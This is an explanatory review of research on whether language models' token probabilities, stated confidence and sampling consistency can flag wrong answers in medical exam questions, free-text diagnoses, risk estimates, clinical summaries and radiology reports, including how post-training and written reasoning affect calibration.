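Suppose post-training gives a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. If the software draws answers in proportion to their probabilities, the average reward is 0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*).

| Probability of "yes" | Average loss in pretraining | Average reward in post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| 0.99 | 1.85 | 0.60 |

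The loss is lowest when the probability matches the true frequency, 0.60, but the reward keeps rising until the model always answers "yes". Real post-training is more complicated and often includes a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, which limits this effect.

Nakkiran and colleagues base their theory on the pretraining half of this argument. If a model were 70% confident on questions it got right 60% of the time, it could reduce its loss by lowering its confidence, and pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement. In their tests of models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families, pretrained models that answered directly were well calibrated, but post-trained models were not reliably so. However, they measured confidence by generating many answers and grouping them by meaning, not by averaging token probabilities.

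Müller and colleagues measured token probabilities directly, on multiple-choice questions. After being trained to follow instructions, many models, though notably not Mistral's, put nearly all the probability on one letter, whether or not it was correct. This is worse than ordinary overconfidence. Inflated scores can still rank correct answers above wrong ones, but if nearly every answer scores close to 1, the scores do little to distinguish them.

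Rewards may favor confidence in other ways too. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that the reward models used in a common form of post-training often give confident responses higher scores, whether or not they are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model always does better by guessing.

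The damage to calibration depends on the kind of training and may be reversible. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) started with a version of Qwen3-4B that had already undergone reinforcement learning (training by reward). Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.163. More reinforcement learning reduced the error only to 0.135, and did so by raising accuracy. Training the model to reproduce correct answers, which uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, reduced it to 0.034.

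Written reasoning also causes high scores, because a diagnosis already named in the reasoning is easy to predict when the model repeats it. The probability of the final diagnosis then mostly reflects agreement with the reasoning, which may be wrong.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) measured the effect on general images, not medical ones. It compared Qwen3-VL-8B answering directly, the same model prompted to reason first, and a version trained to reason. The table shows how well perplexity ranked the answers, with accuracy in parentheses. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0 is no better than random. Since perplexity is 1/S, S would give the same ranking.

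| Test | Direct answer | Prompted to reason | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 0.71 (79%) | 0.21 (76%) | 0.09 (77%) |
| General knowledge | 0.50 (56%) | 0.18 (52%) | 0.07 (56%) |
| Expert exam questions | 0.45 (38%) | 0.12 (46%) | 0.36 (57%) |
| Visual mathematics | 0.41 (64%) | 0.18 (70%) | −0.05 (80%) |

In mathematics, the model trained to reason was much more accurate, but its score separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. If a hospital switched to a more accurate model, the score might therefore no longer identify the remaining errors.

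To find out why, the researchers took 3,900 general-knowledge questions on which the model had mentioned its final answer while reasoning, masked every mention, and recalculated that answer's probability. The ranking measure rose from 0.08 to 0.44, close to the 0.47 for direct answers. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.15. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, so length does not explain the effect.

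Reasoning models differ, though. Müller and colleagues found that gpt-oss and Magistral put almost all the probability on one option early, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept it more spread out across several. The poor results for Qwen3-VL in the table seem to conflict with this. But Müller and colleagues tested single-letter answers, and the reasoning-trained Qwen3-VL did best by far on the expert exam questions, which also have single-letter answers. Token probabilities that work well on exams may not work as well for free-text diagnoses.

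### What the score still captures

S still carries some information, because doubt about an answer often spreads probability over the alternatives. In the "Anticholinergic Toxicity" case, the low probability of "Ant" was a sign of possible error, but averaging hid it. Multiple-choice questions avoid most of the problems with wording and length, and Nakkiran and colleagues cite strong evidence that pretrained models are typically well calibrated on such questions.

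Token-based scores can also do as well as methods that need more computation. When the model in Welch and colleagues' study answered directly, perplexity ranked its pet-breed answers better than sampling consistency (0.71 against 0.53), which required ten runs per image. On three sets of medical image questions, Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.66 for the mean log-probability. None of the eight other methods they initially compared, including detectors trained on the models' internal states, exceeded 0.70 on any set. The token score was nearly as good as the best of these methods and needed no extra computation, but it still ranked a wrong answer above a right one about a third of the time.

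## Evidence from exam questions and yes-or-no diagnoses

On a multiple-choice question, the generation-confidence score is the probability of the letter the model chose, which largely removes the problems of length, wording and omission. If token probabilities can separate right answers from wrong ones on any task, they should do so on this one.

### Nine models on US licensing questions

Bentegeac and colleagues ran the main test of this case in 2024. They gave nine models 2,522 medical licensing questions from the MedQA question bank. Each model named the letter of its answer in a fixed sentence, then rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers took the letter's probability from the API and measured how well the probability and the stated confidence each ranked right answers above wrong ones. They could not include Claude or Gemini models because their APIs did not supply log-probabilities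 at the time.

The cut-off in the table is the token probability that best separated right answers from wrong ones for that model.

| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | Cut-off | Right above cut-off | Right below cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 100% | 98% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1-70b | 0.58 | 0.84 | 99% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 100% | 94% | 57% |
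| Gemma 2-27b | 0.56 | 0.76 | 100% | 85% | 47% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 | 91% | 84% | 48% |
| Gemma 2-9b | 0.60 | 0.74 | 100% | 78% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1-8b | 0.56 | 0.73 | 91% | 78% | 45% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 92% | 82% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.70 | 98% | 73% | 45% |

Token probability distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did for every model. Stated confidence did badly because the models typically rated themselves between 90 and 100, in multiples of five, whether they were right or wrong. (The paper's abstract differs slightly from its table. It gives AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.68 for stated confidence and 0.71 as the lowest for token probability, but the table has 0.70 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.)

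The token score also worked better in more accurate models. GPT-4o answered 89% of the questions correctly, and Phi-3-Mini answered 56.5%. The researchers suggest that a model with more medical knowledge spreads its probability over several answer letters mainly when it lacks the knowledge to answer the question.

### The same results per 1,000 questions

GPT-4o's accuracy was 89%, so it would get 890 of 1,000 questions right and 110 wrong. At its best cut-off, 79% of the right answers and 13% of the wrong ones scored high enough to be accepted. The same calculation gives very different results for two weaker models.

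| Model | Accepted, right | Accepted, wrong | Deferred, right | Deferred, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 703 | 14 | 187 | 96 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 397 | 148 | 204 | 251 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 249 | 52 | 316 | 383 |

Of 1,000 answers, a system using GPT-4o would accept 717, 14 of them wrong, and send 283 to a clinician, 96 of them wrong. The clinician would read about 28% of the answers and see 87% of the errors. If the system used stated confidence instead of token probabilities, at its own best cut-off, it would accept only 616 answers, 29 of them wrong. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, more than a quarter of the accepted answers would be wrong.

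These figures probably overstate how well the cut-offs work somewhat. The researchers chose each cut-off using the same questions they tested it on, and their criterion ignored how much worse it is to accept an error than to review an answer unnecessarily.

The cut-offs are also hard to use in practice. Four of the nine round to 100%, so they are at least 0.995. More than 700 of every 1,000 GPT-4o answers have probabilities between 0.995 and 1. A hospital that wanted fewer than 14 errors would have to distinguish a probability of 0.998 from one of 0.9998, and that difference may not be meaningful. The logit function that Shrestha and Kim used would spread these values out, but it cannot add information. Because so many probabilities are close to 1, a minor change to the model or the prompt could also move many answers across the cut-off.

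### Calibration, language and prompt

All nine models tended to be overconfident, and the smaller ones were the worst calibrated. GPT-4o's calibration error was under 10 percentage points for both token probability and stated confidence.

Bentegeac and colleagues repeated the test on licensing questions from India, mainland China, Taiwan and France. Token probability again outperformed stated confidence, but on the mainland Chinese questions its AUROC fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1-8b. The researchers attributed the drop in these models' accuracy to a lack of Chinese training text. A score that works in English may therefore be nearly useless in another language, at least with a small model.

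Changes to the prompt mattered less. Telling the models that they were medical experts made little difference, and three worked examples raised the AUROC of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 0.70 to 0.74. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found much larger effects when models answered general questions in free text. They kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The average geometric mean was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer, and the AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76. When the models answered with a letter instead, prompt wording had far less effect on how token confidence compared with stated confidence. Exam results may therefore make token scores look more stable than they are. Kim and Kang recommend setting any threshold under the prompt that the system will use.

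Bentegeac and colleagues also scored the models' whole replies by perplexity, including the fixed wording and the confidence rating. Each reply was a couple of short sentences, and only one token in it was the answer. For every model, this score performed worse than scoring the answer letter alone, and for Llama 3.1-70b the AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.77. This result bears directly on longer outputs.

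### Tests from 2026

The leading models of 2026 are much stronger than GPT-4o, but there is little evidence on their token probabilities, largely because few of their APIs return them. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, came closest to a replication. In September 2026 they gave GPT-6 Sol 1,373 questions in the style of the US exam. They requested log-probabilities with reasoning turned off, but the data were incomplete, so their main results use stated confidence, where the model writes a probability for every option.

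Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.80 with reasoning and 0.82 without, far above the 2024 range of 0.51 to 0.70 and not far below the AUROC of GPT-4o's token probabilities. The newer model may not account for all of the improvement, because the questions were different and asking for a probability per option may work better than asking for one rating. Still, the 2024 case for token probabilities rested partly on the poor performance of stated confidence, and that part now looks weaker.

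GPT-6 Sol remained overconfident. With reasoning, it gave 93% of its answers a probability of at least 0.9, and 86% of those were right. This group contained 180 of its 237 errors. A stricter cut-off that accepted about half the questions raised accuracy to 94%.

The same study tested Jev 1.13, a model that returns a probability for each option on a fixed list instead of writing text. These probabilities come directly from the model, though they are not token probabilities. On the exam questions, Jev's AUROC was 0.845, and answers scored at least 0.9 were right 93% of the time. On difficult diagnostic cases taken from case reports, the AUROC fell to 0.645, and answers that met the same cut-off were right 76% of the time. Both sets were multiple choice, so the drop came from the kind of question, not the answer format.

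Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, measured token probabilities in November 2026, but on two small models from 2024. Qwen2.5-7B gave its chosen letter a probability above 0.99 on 69% of the English questions, and only 66% of those answers were right. Its scores still helped somewhat to separate right answers from wrong ones, as the error rate was 44% across all the English questions but 10% among the fifth with the widest gap between the top two options. The AUROC was 0.73 on the English questions and 0.65 on the Arabic ones, although the Arabic set came from different exams and covered different subjects.

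The other model, the Arabic-focused Jais-adapted-7B, often answered with an Arabic letter instead of a Latin one, so even a one-letter answer can have more than one wording. When Mariya counted only the Latin letters, the model's apparent choice changed on 35% of the Arabic questions. The AUROC was poor either way, at 0.58 or 0.59.

Studies of other commercial models have used confidence scores that need only the output text. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and found that agreement among 20 repeated answers was better calibrated than the models' stated confidence.

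### Token probabilities as the risk of a disease

Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) reached a far more negative conclusion in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*. They asked whether a token probability could serve as a pre-test probability, the chance that a patient has a disease before further tests. They used data from 660 patients at a US medical center. Physicians who reviewed the charts found sepsis in 43% of the patients, arrhythmia in 16% and congestive heart failure in 11%.

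The researchers turned each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results into a sentence, then asked Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B whether the patient had the disease, with "A" for yes and "B" for no. They rescaled the two letters' scores to add up to 1 and used the score for "A" as the estimate of the patient's risk. For comparison, they trained XGBoost, a conventional classifier built from decision trees, on the same measurements.

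The token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.499 and stated confidence had one of 0.509, both about what guessing would give. Every token probability fell between 0.323 and 0.337, so the models gave patients with sepsis almost exactly the same risk as patients without it. XGBoost did better on all three diseases.

Checking only calibration could have missed this failure. For sepsis, the token probabilities had a calibration error of 0.07, slightly lower than XGBoost's 0.09, because a constant risk of about one third is not far from the true rate of 43%. For heart failure, the error was 0.21 or more.

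The models' internal representations of the text contained information from the patients' data that the probability of "A" did not reflect. When the researchers trained XGBoost on these representations, its AUROC for sepsis nearly matched that of the classifier trained on the raw measurements.

### Confidence in an answer and the chance of a disease

Bentegeac and colleagues and Gao and colleagues used the probability of a single letter to measure different things. Suppose a model gives three patients these probabilities of sepsis.

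| Patient | Probability of "yes" | Answer | Confidence in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | no | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.45 | no | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.90 | yes | 0.90 |

A clinician checking doubtful answers should start with patient 2, while one looking for sepsis should start with patient 3. Patient 1 has the highest confidence score and the lowest risk of sepsis.

A model can also be highly accurate but useless for estimating risk. In Gao's study, the probability of "yes" was never above one half, so each model would in effect have answered "no" for every patient. For heart failure, those answers would be 89% accurate, the same as GPT-4o on the licensing questions, but would miss every patient with the disease.

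The two tasks differ in difficulty as well. An exam question has one agreed answer, and its author normally includes the facts needed to reach it. But a few vital signs and blood results may fit several diseases, so even an ideal doctor might only be able to say that the chance of sepsis is 30%. The model's probability of "yes" would then have to be 0.30 to be useful as a risk estimate. A model that is good at choosing the most likely exam answer has not necessarily learned to produce that number.

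A model asked for its confidence in a yes-or-no answer can instead give the probability that the finding is present. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro whether children's wrist X-rays showed a fracture, and how confident they were. GPT-4o gave high numbers with most of its "yes" answers and low numbers with most of its "no" answers, as if the question had been how likely a fracture was. The analysis treated these numbers as confidence in the answer and found an AUROC of 0.49. The mix-up may explain part of that result, but it cannot explain Gemini's result, because Gemini gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images.

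Gu, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Medical Predictions of Large Language Models*, compared token probabilities with probabilities that models wrote in their answers. They tested six large open models on two-option questions from five datasets. Four contained exam questions, and the fifth contained questions about patients' social circumstances, drawn from the notes of 200 patients at Mass General Brigham. Token probabilities did better for every model and dataset except Llama 3.1-70B on the US licensing questions. The written probabilities mostly came in steps of ten points, and a model sometimes gave its own answer less than a 50% chance of being correct.

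However, Gu and colleagues' AUROC measured how well the probability of option A separated questions where A was correct from those where B was. This figure depends on the model's accuracy as well as on whether its probabilities are lower when it is wrong. A model that is right 90% of the time and always gives its chosen option a probability of 0.99 would have an AUROC of 0.90 by this measure, but only 0.5 by Bentegeac's, because its probabilities are the same for right and wrong answers. The study is good evidence that token probabilities work better than written ones, but its high AUROCs do not show how many errors the score would catch in a hospital. Gu and colleagues found that most probabilities were close to 0 or 1 even when the prediction was wrong.

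### Can token probabilities estimate risk after all?

The prompt may partly explain Gao and colleagues' result. Their models saw no example patients, and the extremely narrow range of scores suggests that the prompt barely got them to use the data. Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, included 10 to 50 patients with known outcomes in the prompt, then asked GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B about a new one. They calculated the risk from the probability of the model's answer, such as "dies" or "survives". The three tasks were to predict death from sepsis, spread of stomach cancer to the lymph nodes, and the subtype of acute leukemia.

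With only 10 example patients, the models achieved AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.94, better than conventional methods trained on the same 10. The advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the names of the measurements and outcomes with codes, so the models must have relied on medical knowledge. All three datasets became public after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized the answers. But the raw probabilities clustered near 0 and 1 and were very poorly calibrated until the researchers corrected them. Both authors work at the company TinyPred and may have a commercial interest in the method.

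Token probabilities can sometimes rank patients by risk, but a model's strong exam results do not guarantee that its probabilities will do so. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, tested 14 models on notes from NYU Langone Health, giving them no examples or further training. The best, DeepSeek R1, had an AUROC of 0.94 for death in hospital but only 0.60 to 0.71 for the other four tasks, which included readmission and length of stay. Several models that ranked highly on MedQA, the source of Bentegeac's questions, also did poorly on the hospital tasks. A far smaller model trained on the hospital's notes and outcomes averaged 0.85.

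In *DDO*, Jia, Jia and colleagues (2025) had a model answer "True" or "False" for each disease on a list of candidates and chose the disease with the highest probability of "True". They report that untrained models often fail to distinguish diseases with overlapping symptoms, such as pneumonia and a common respiratory infection, so they trained theirs on labeled cases.

### What exam questions leave out

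The answer choices in exam questions almost always include the right one, which isn't guaranteed when a model chooses from a list of diagnoses for a real case. The questions that Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho used included 162 whose correct answer was "I don't know or cannot answer", some of them about an organ that does not exist. GPT-6 Sol chose that option for 8.6% of these 162 questions. Without such an option, a wrong answer can get a high confidence score, as in the earlier example of a list that left out appendicitis.

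The one-letter method also works poorly for models that reason before they answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) points out that the probability of a letter as the first token does not measure the answer the model eventually gives. Software could read the letter's probability after the reasoning instead, but by then the reasoning may have made that letter almost certain.

Exam answers are also easier to grade, because a letter is either right or wrong. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) notes that clinical answers vary in detail and are often partly correct. If a model writes "pneumonia" and the patient has aspiration pneumonia, which is caused by inhaling food or fluid, researchers have to decide whether that counts as an error before they can calculate an AUROC. When an answer takes several tokens, they also have to decide how to combine the token probabilities.

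## Evidence from free-text diagnoses and clinical summaries

Token scores have mostly done worse on free-text answers than on exam letters, and on page-long summaries they are often close to guessing.

### Diagnoses and treatments in a few words

In spring 2024, a team that included physicians tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B on about 720 open-ended cases that asked for a diagnosis or a treatment. The cases were 418 US medical licensing questions with the answer options removed, 200 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and 105 scenarios the team wrote. Two blinded physicians graded each answer, agreeing 93% of the time, and a third settled disagreements.

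The team calculated the average and minimum token probability of each answer. They compared these with stated confidence and with sampling consistency over 15 runs. They measured consistency in two ways: GPT-4 counted how many of the 15 answers matched the most common one, and a smaller model turned each answer into a list of numbers, which the team used to calculate how similar the answers were. The table gives the AUROC of the better consistency method for each model.

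| Model | Accuracy, journal cases | Accuracy, licensing questions | AUROC, diagnosis | AUROC, treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 23% | 49% | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 | 32% | 69% | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Llama 2 70B | 14% | 22% | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3 70B | 26% | 48% | 0.68 | 0.75 |

The token scores often had an AUROC below 0.70, which the team had set as the lowest acceptable value. For diagnosis, only GPT-3.5's scores reached 0.70. Those scores were also well calibrated, whether the team used the average or the minimum token probability. Token probability beat both alternatives in only one comparison, Llama 2's choice of treatments, where the best consistency method had an AUROC of only 0.56.

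The newer model in each family had worse token scores than the older one but better stated confidence. Bentegeac and colleagues found the opposite on exam letters, where GPT-4o had the best token scores. Written reasoning may explain the difference. Nearly all the prompts in the open-ended test asked the model to reason first, and reasoning first sharply weakened token scores in Welch and colleagues' image tests. This is a guess, because the open-ended test did not include a version without reasoning.

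Almost every score worked better for diagnoses than for treatments. This may be because several treatments are often reasonable for the same patient, so low confidence in one doesn't necessarily mean it is wrong.

The similarity calculation for sampling consistency ranked answers best, but nearly all its values lay between 0.8 and 1, so a hospital would need reference cases to interpret them. GPT-4's counts ranked answers slightly less well (0.66 to 0.74) but were closer to the actual accuracy.

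### Long answers to exam questions

Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested ten open models on 1,810 questions from eleven specialties. Six models were general-purpose, two were trained on biomedical text and two were trained to reason. Each question had four options, and the model wrote a long answer with the letter of its choice in square brackets. Software graded the letter, as in a multiple-choice exam, but the token scores covered the whole answer.

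Most scores computed from a single answer had poor discrimination and calibration, and using the minimum or maximum token probability instead of the average made almost no difference. The table gives the AUROC for the two reasoning models, with the calibration error in parentheses.

| Score | DeepSeek-R1-70B | s1.1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.66 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.16) |
| Log-probability of the whole answer | 0.69 (0.10) | 0.77 (0.13) |
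| Features of the reasoning | 0.79 (0.01) | 0.77 (0.04) |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.84 (0.05) | 0.86 (0.07) |

The average log-probability, which ranks answers exactly as S does, came last for both models. The log-probability of the whole answer, which is the same sum without dividing by length, did slightly better. Dividing by length may have removed useful information here, because a model may write more when a question is difficult for it.

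The third row supports that idea. Testoni and Calixto counted the tokens, questions and occurrences of "Wait" in each model's reasoning, then fitted a simple regression to predict from these counts whether the answer was right. The regression did at least as well as either token score and needed no access to probabilities. Its very low calibration error can't be fairly compared with those of the other scores, though, because it was fitted using the correct answers to 40% of the questions, while the other scores were raw. Recalibration might have reduced their errors too.

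The last row probably overstates how well sampling would work in a clinic, because software could group the ten answers by the letter in brackets, without comparing the meanings of differently worded diagnoses. The range of 0.68 to 0.79 from the open-ended diagnoses of 2024 is likely a better guide, even though it comes from older models.

Results also varied by specialty. DeepSeek-R1 answered 93% of the clinical psychology questions correctly but only 31% of those on speech and language pathology, where guessing would give 25%. The most accurate model did not always have the most useful confidence score. In obstetrics and gynecology, the smallest model, Llama 3.2-3B, answered only 51% of questions correctly, but agreement among its answers separated right answers from wrong ones better than for any other model. On questions about procedures and operations, a biomedical model, OpenBioLLM-70B,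 had the highest accuracy but the worst discrimination and calibration. These results used agreement among answers, not token probabilities, but they are a reason to check any confidence score separately in each specialty.

### Diagnoses as information accumulates

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* tested how a model's confidence changes as it receives more of a case. The researchers used 171 synthetic dialogues from the DDXPlus dataset, 231 doctor-patient dialogues from MediTOD, and 181 MedQA questions without their answer options. They gave the model 1% of each case (a single exchange or sentence), then 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, and asked for a diagnosis each time. The paper does not state who or what judged whether the diagnoses were correct.

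Ten of the 27 confidence methods used the token probabilities of a single answer. The researchers ran these only on Llama 3.1, because GPT-4.1 is a closed model. One of the ten was perplexity, the reciprocal of S. The table gives the AUROC on Llama 3.1 for the best method of each kind and for MedConf, the researchers' own method.

| Method | DDXPlus | MediTOD | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading token method | 0.593 | 0.560 | 0.766 |
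| Leading consistency method | 0.652 | 0.628 | 0.685 |
| Leading stated-confidence method | 0.670 | 0.636 | 0.641 |
| MedConf | 0.722 | 0.687 | 0.796 |

Token methods did better than consistency and ordinary stated confidence on the licensing questions and worse than both on the dialogues. The best token method also varied by dataset. On MedQA it was entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all possible next tokens, but on DDXPlus entropy had an AUROC of 0.501, about the same as guessing. A hospital that chose entropy for its results on exam cases could have ended up with a score that was useless for conversations with patients.

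The table is generous to the token methods, since it shows the leading one of ten, chosen on the same cases. (The paper also calls the discrimination of the arithmetic mean on DDXPlus "excellent", which is hard to reconcile with a leading token result of 0.593.)

The paper's other main measure is how closely average confidence followed accuracy as the model received more information. For perplexity, the correlation was 0.98 on MedQA, 0.51 on DDXPlus and 0.43 on MediTOD. Each correlation is calculated from only six points, one per information level, so it has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Across 27 methods and three datasets, some correlations would probably exceed that threshold by chance.

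Even a genuine correlation of this kind is of little use for judging individual patients. A score based only on how much of the case the model had seen might give every patient 0.20 at the second level and 0.40 at the third. Accuracy rose fairly steadily with information, so this score would have a correlation close to 1. But a clinician could not use it to decide which diagnoses to check at a given level, because every patient there would have the same score. GPT-4.1's stated confidence on MediTOD came close to this, with a correlation of 0.98 and an AUROC of only 0.63.

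The researchers also used the scores to decide when to end a simulated consultation. The model questioned a virtual patient until its confidence passed a threshold, then gave a diagnosis.

| Score | Average utterances per consultation | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of token probabilities | 5.2 | 24% |
| Sampling consistency | 18.0 | 30% |
| Stated confidence | 25.0 | 36% |
| MedConf | 17.8 | 36% |

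The token score was high almost from the start, so the model stopped asking questions too early. A higher threshold would have made its consultations longer and perhaps more accurate, so the comparison depends partly on the thresholds the researchers chose. Every method got less than 40% of the diagnoses right.

### How MedConf checks the evidence

MedConf is a form of stated confidence. In its four-step process, the model has to compare the case with medical references before it gives a number.

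1. The model writes a diagnosis.
2. Software searches medical articles, textbooks and Wikipedia for the 15 passages most relevant to that diagnosis.
3. The model turns the passages into a list of expected findings and grades the importance of each as strong, moderate or weak.
4. The model marks each finding as supported by the case, missing from it or contradicted by it, and then writes a confidence score from 0 to 100.

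The paper works through a patient who reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever. Llama 3.1 diagnosed appendicitis, which it wrote as three tokens with probabilities of 0.32, 0.97 and nearly 1. Their arithmetic mean is 0.76, and S would be 0.68. When the researchers ran the case 15 times, the model wrote appendicitis ten times, a consistency of 0.67. Asked to explain its reasoning and then rate its confidence, it gave 60. (It actually wrote that it rated its "uncertainty" as 60, so even this number is ambiguous.)

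MedConf's score was 30. Nausea and fever supported the diagnosis, but the patient had not mentioned pain in the lower right of the abdomen, and there was no physical examination, blood count or scan. The other scores were higher because they were calculated without checking for missing evidence.

MedConf had the highest AUROC for both models on all three datasets, though its values were only 0.67 to 0.80. It uses only the model's text, so it also works when the API doesn't return token probabilities. It needs extra searches and model calls, so it is slower and more expensive than a token score.

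Its advantage also seems to depend on the importance grades. When the researchers removed them, the AUROC on DDXPlus with Llama 3.1 fell to 0.639, lower than the 0.670 from asking the model for a confidence score. The size of that drop is unclear, because the paper gives the full method's AUROC as 0.722 in one table and 0.772 in another.

Token probabilities did have one clear advantage over ordinary stated confidence, in that they varied less when the researchers added a reworded repetition of something already in the dialogue. For the same patient, stated confidence typically varied by about 48% of its average value, compared with 15% for the mean token probability and 12% for MedConf. The short consultations showed, however, that a stable score can still be wrong.

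### Hospital summaries and the people who judge them

A hospital record has no single correct summary. *Confidence Is Not Probability* (2026) tested 2,000 summaries that four open models (Phi-4, Llama 3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5) wrote from the hospital records of 500 cases. Token log-probability had an AUROC of 0.583 for identifying reliable summaries. BERTScore, a standard measure of text similarity, did little better at 0.607.

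The researchers proposed a different approach, ClinTrust, which combines 26 features from checks of the summary, such as whether it includes the important facts, whether its numbers match the record, whether the record implies the summary's statements, and whether other summaries of the same case agree with it. ClinTrust had an AUROC of 0.846 when GPT-5, running in OpenAI's Codex, judged the summaries, but only 0.695 when two physicians judged 200 of them.

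The judges disagreed enormously about how many summaries were problematic.

| Judge | Summaries called problematic |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 in Codex | 93.4% |
| Physicians | 59.5% |
| Phi-4 | 10.5% |

If a hospital had accepted every summary, its error rate would have been about 10% according to one judge, Phi-4, and 93% according to another. Phi-4 may have been lenient because it had also written some of the summaries.

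Agreement between pairs of judges, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.009 to 0.151, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. These low values follow partly from the rates in the table. If GPT-5 and Phi-4 judged the same summaries at those rates, their kappa could not exceed about 0.02, even if GPT-5 objected to every summary that Phi-4 did. The judges may have had very different thresholds for calling a summary problematic, which could partly explain the low values, so these do not prove that the judges saw different errors.

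Unreliable labels limit what any test of a confidence score can find. Suppose that half of a set of summaries are good and half are bad, a score ranks every good one above every bad one, and the judge mislabels 20% of each group at random. If we pick one summary labeled good and one labeled bad, both labels are right 64% of the time, and the score ranks the pair in the expected order. Both labels are wrong 4% of the time, and the order is reversed. In the other 32% of pairs, the two summaries are of the same quality, so the score ranks them in the expected order half the time. The measured AUROC is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, although the true AUROC is 1.

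For a score whose true AUROC is *A*, the same judge would produce

measured AUROC = 0.2 + 0.6*A*

A measured value of 0.583 would then correspond to a true value of 0.64. Random labeling errors might therefore have made token log-probability look worse than it was, but even 0.64 is weak.

Systematic errors in a judge's labels can instead make a score look better than it is. If a judge rates short summaries too low, a feature that measures length will seem to predict quality. This may partly explain why ClinTrust did so much better against GPT-5's labels than against the physicians'. A high AUROC against an AI judge could reflect the judge's biases in addition to errors in the summaries.

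AI judges sometimes agree more closely with people than this. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models interpreting chest X-rays, an AI judge's ratings of error severity were within one point of human ratings for 97.1% of the outputs both rated. However, the scale appears to have only a few points, with 3 as the most serious, so being within one point is a fairly loose standard.

Another difficulty with labeling whole documents is that most long documents contain some error. Each physician in the summary study found only one of the 200 summaries fully trustworthy. In *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026), an exploratory review found at least one major problem in 21 of 22 generated reports. If nearly every document is bad, a score for the whole document can separate only a few good ones from the rest, and its AUROC depends on those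 few.

Even a low error rate per sentence can leave errors in many notes. Clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from AI-generated notes for *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025). They found invented information in 1.47% of the sentences, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, and 44% of these inventions could have affected the patient's diagnosis or care. They also found an omission rate of 3.45%. If inventions occurred independently at the 1.47% rate, about 52% of 50-sentence notes would contain at least one.

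### Radiology reports, in whole and in part

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation*, scored whole chest X-ray reports written by the model RaDialog. For each X-ray they generated ten extra reports and averaged the negative logarithm of S over them, so a higher value meant more uncertainty. They compared this average with GREEN, an automatic measure of how well a report matches the one a radiologist wrote.

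The correlation was −0.36, so less certain reports tended to be less accurate. The paper's method, which measured whether the ten extra reports agreed with the original on the clinical facts, had a stronger correlation of −0.53. This comparison somewhat favored the paper's method, because GREEN was used to measure both agreement and accuracy. But the method also did better on accuracy measures that did not involve GREEN. On one that compares the findings and body parts named in each report, for example, the correlations were −0.28 for agreement and −0.14 for the token score.

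Rejecting the 20% of reports with the least agreement raised the average GREEN score of the rest by 10%. But agreement was almost uncorrelated with accuracy (−0.08) in reports involving pneumothorax, which can be an emergency. The researchers suggest that the model had seen too few cases of the condition in training.

The study also applied a version of the agreement method to single sentences. The least certain sentence in a report was the least accurate one 82.9% of the time, but the most certain sentence was the most accurate only 59.1% of the time. The method was therefore better at finding a sentence to check than at finding one safe to skip, and a system that accepts text without review needs to do the latter.

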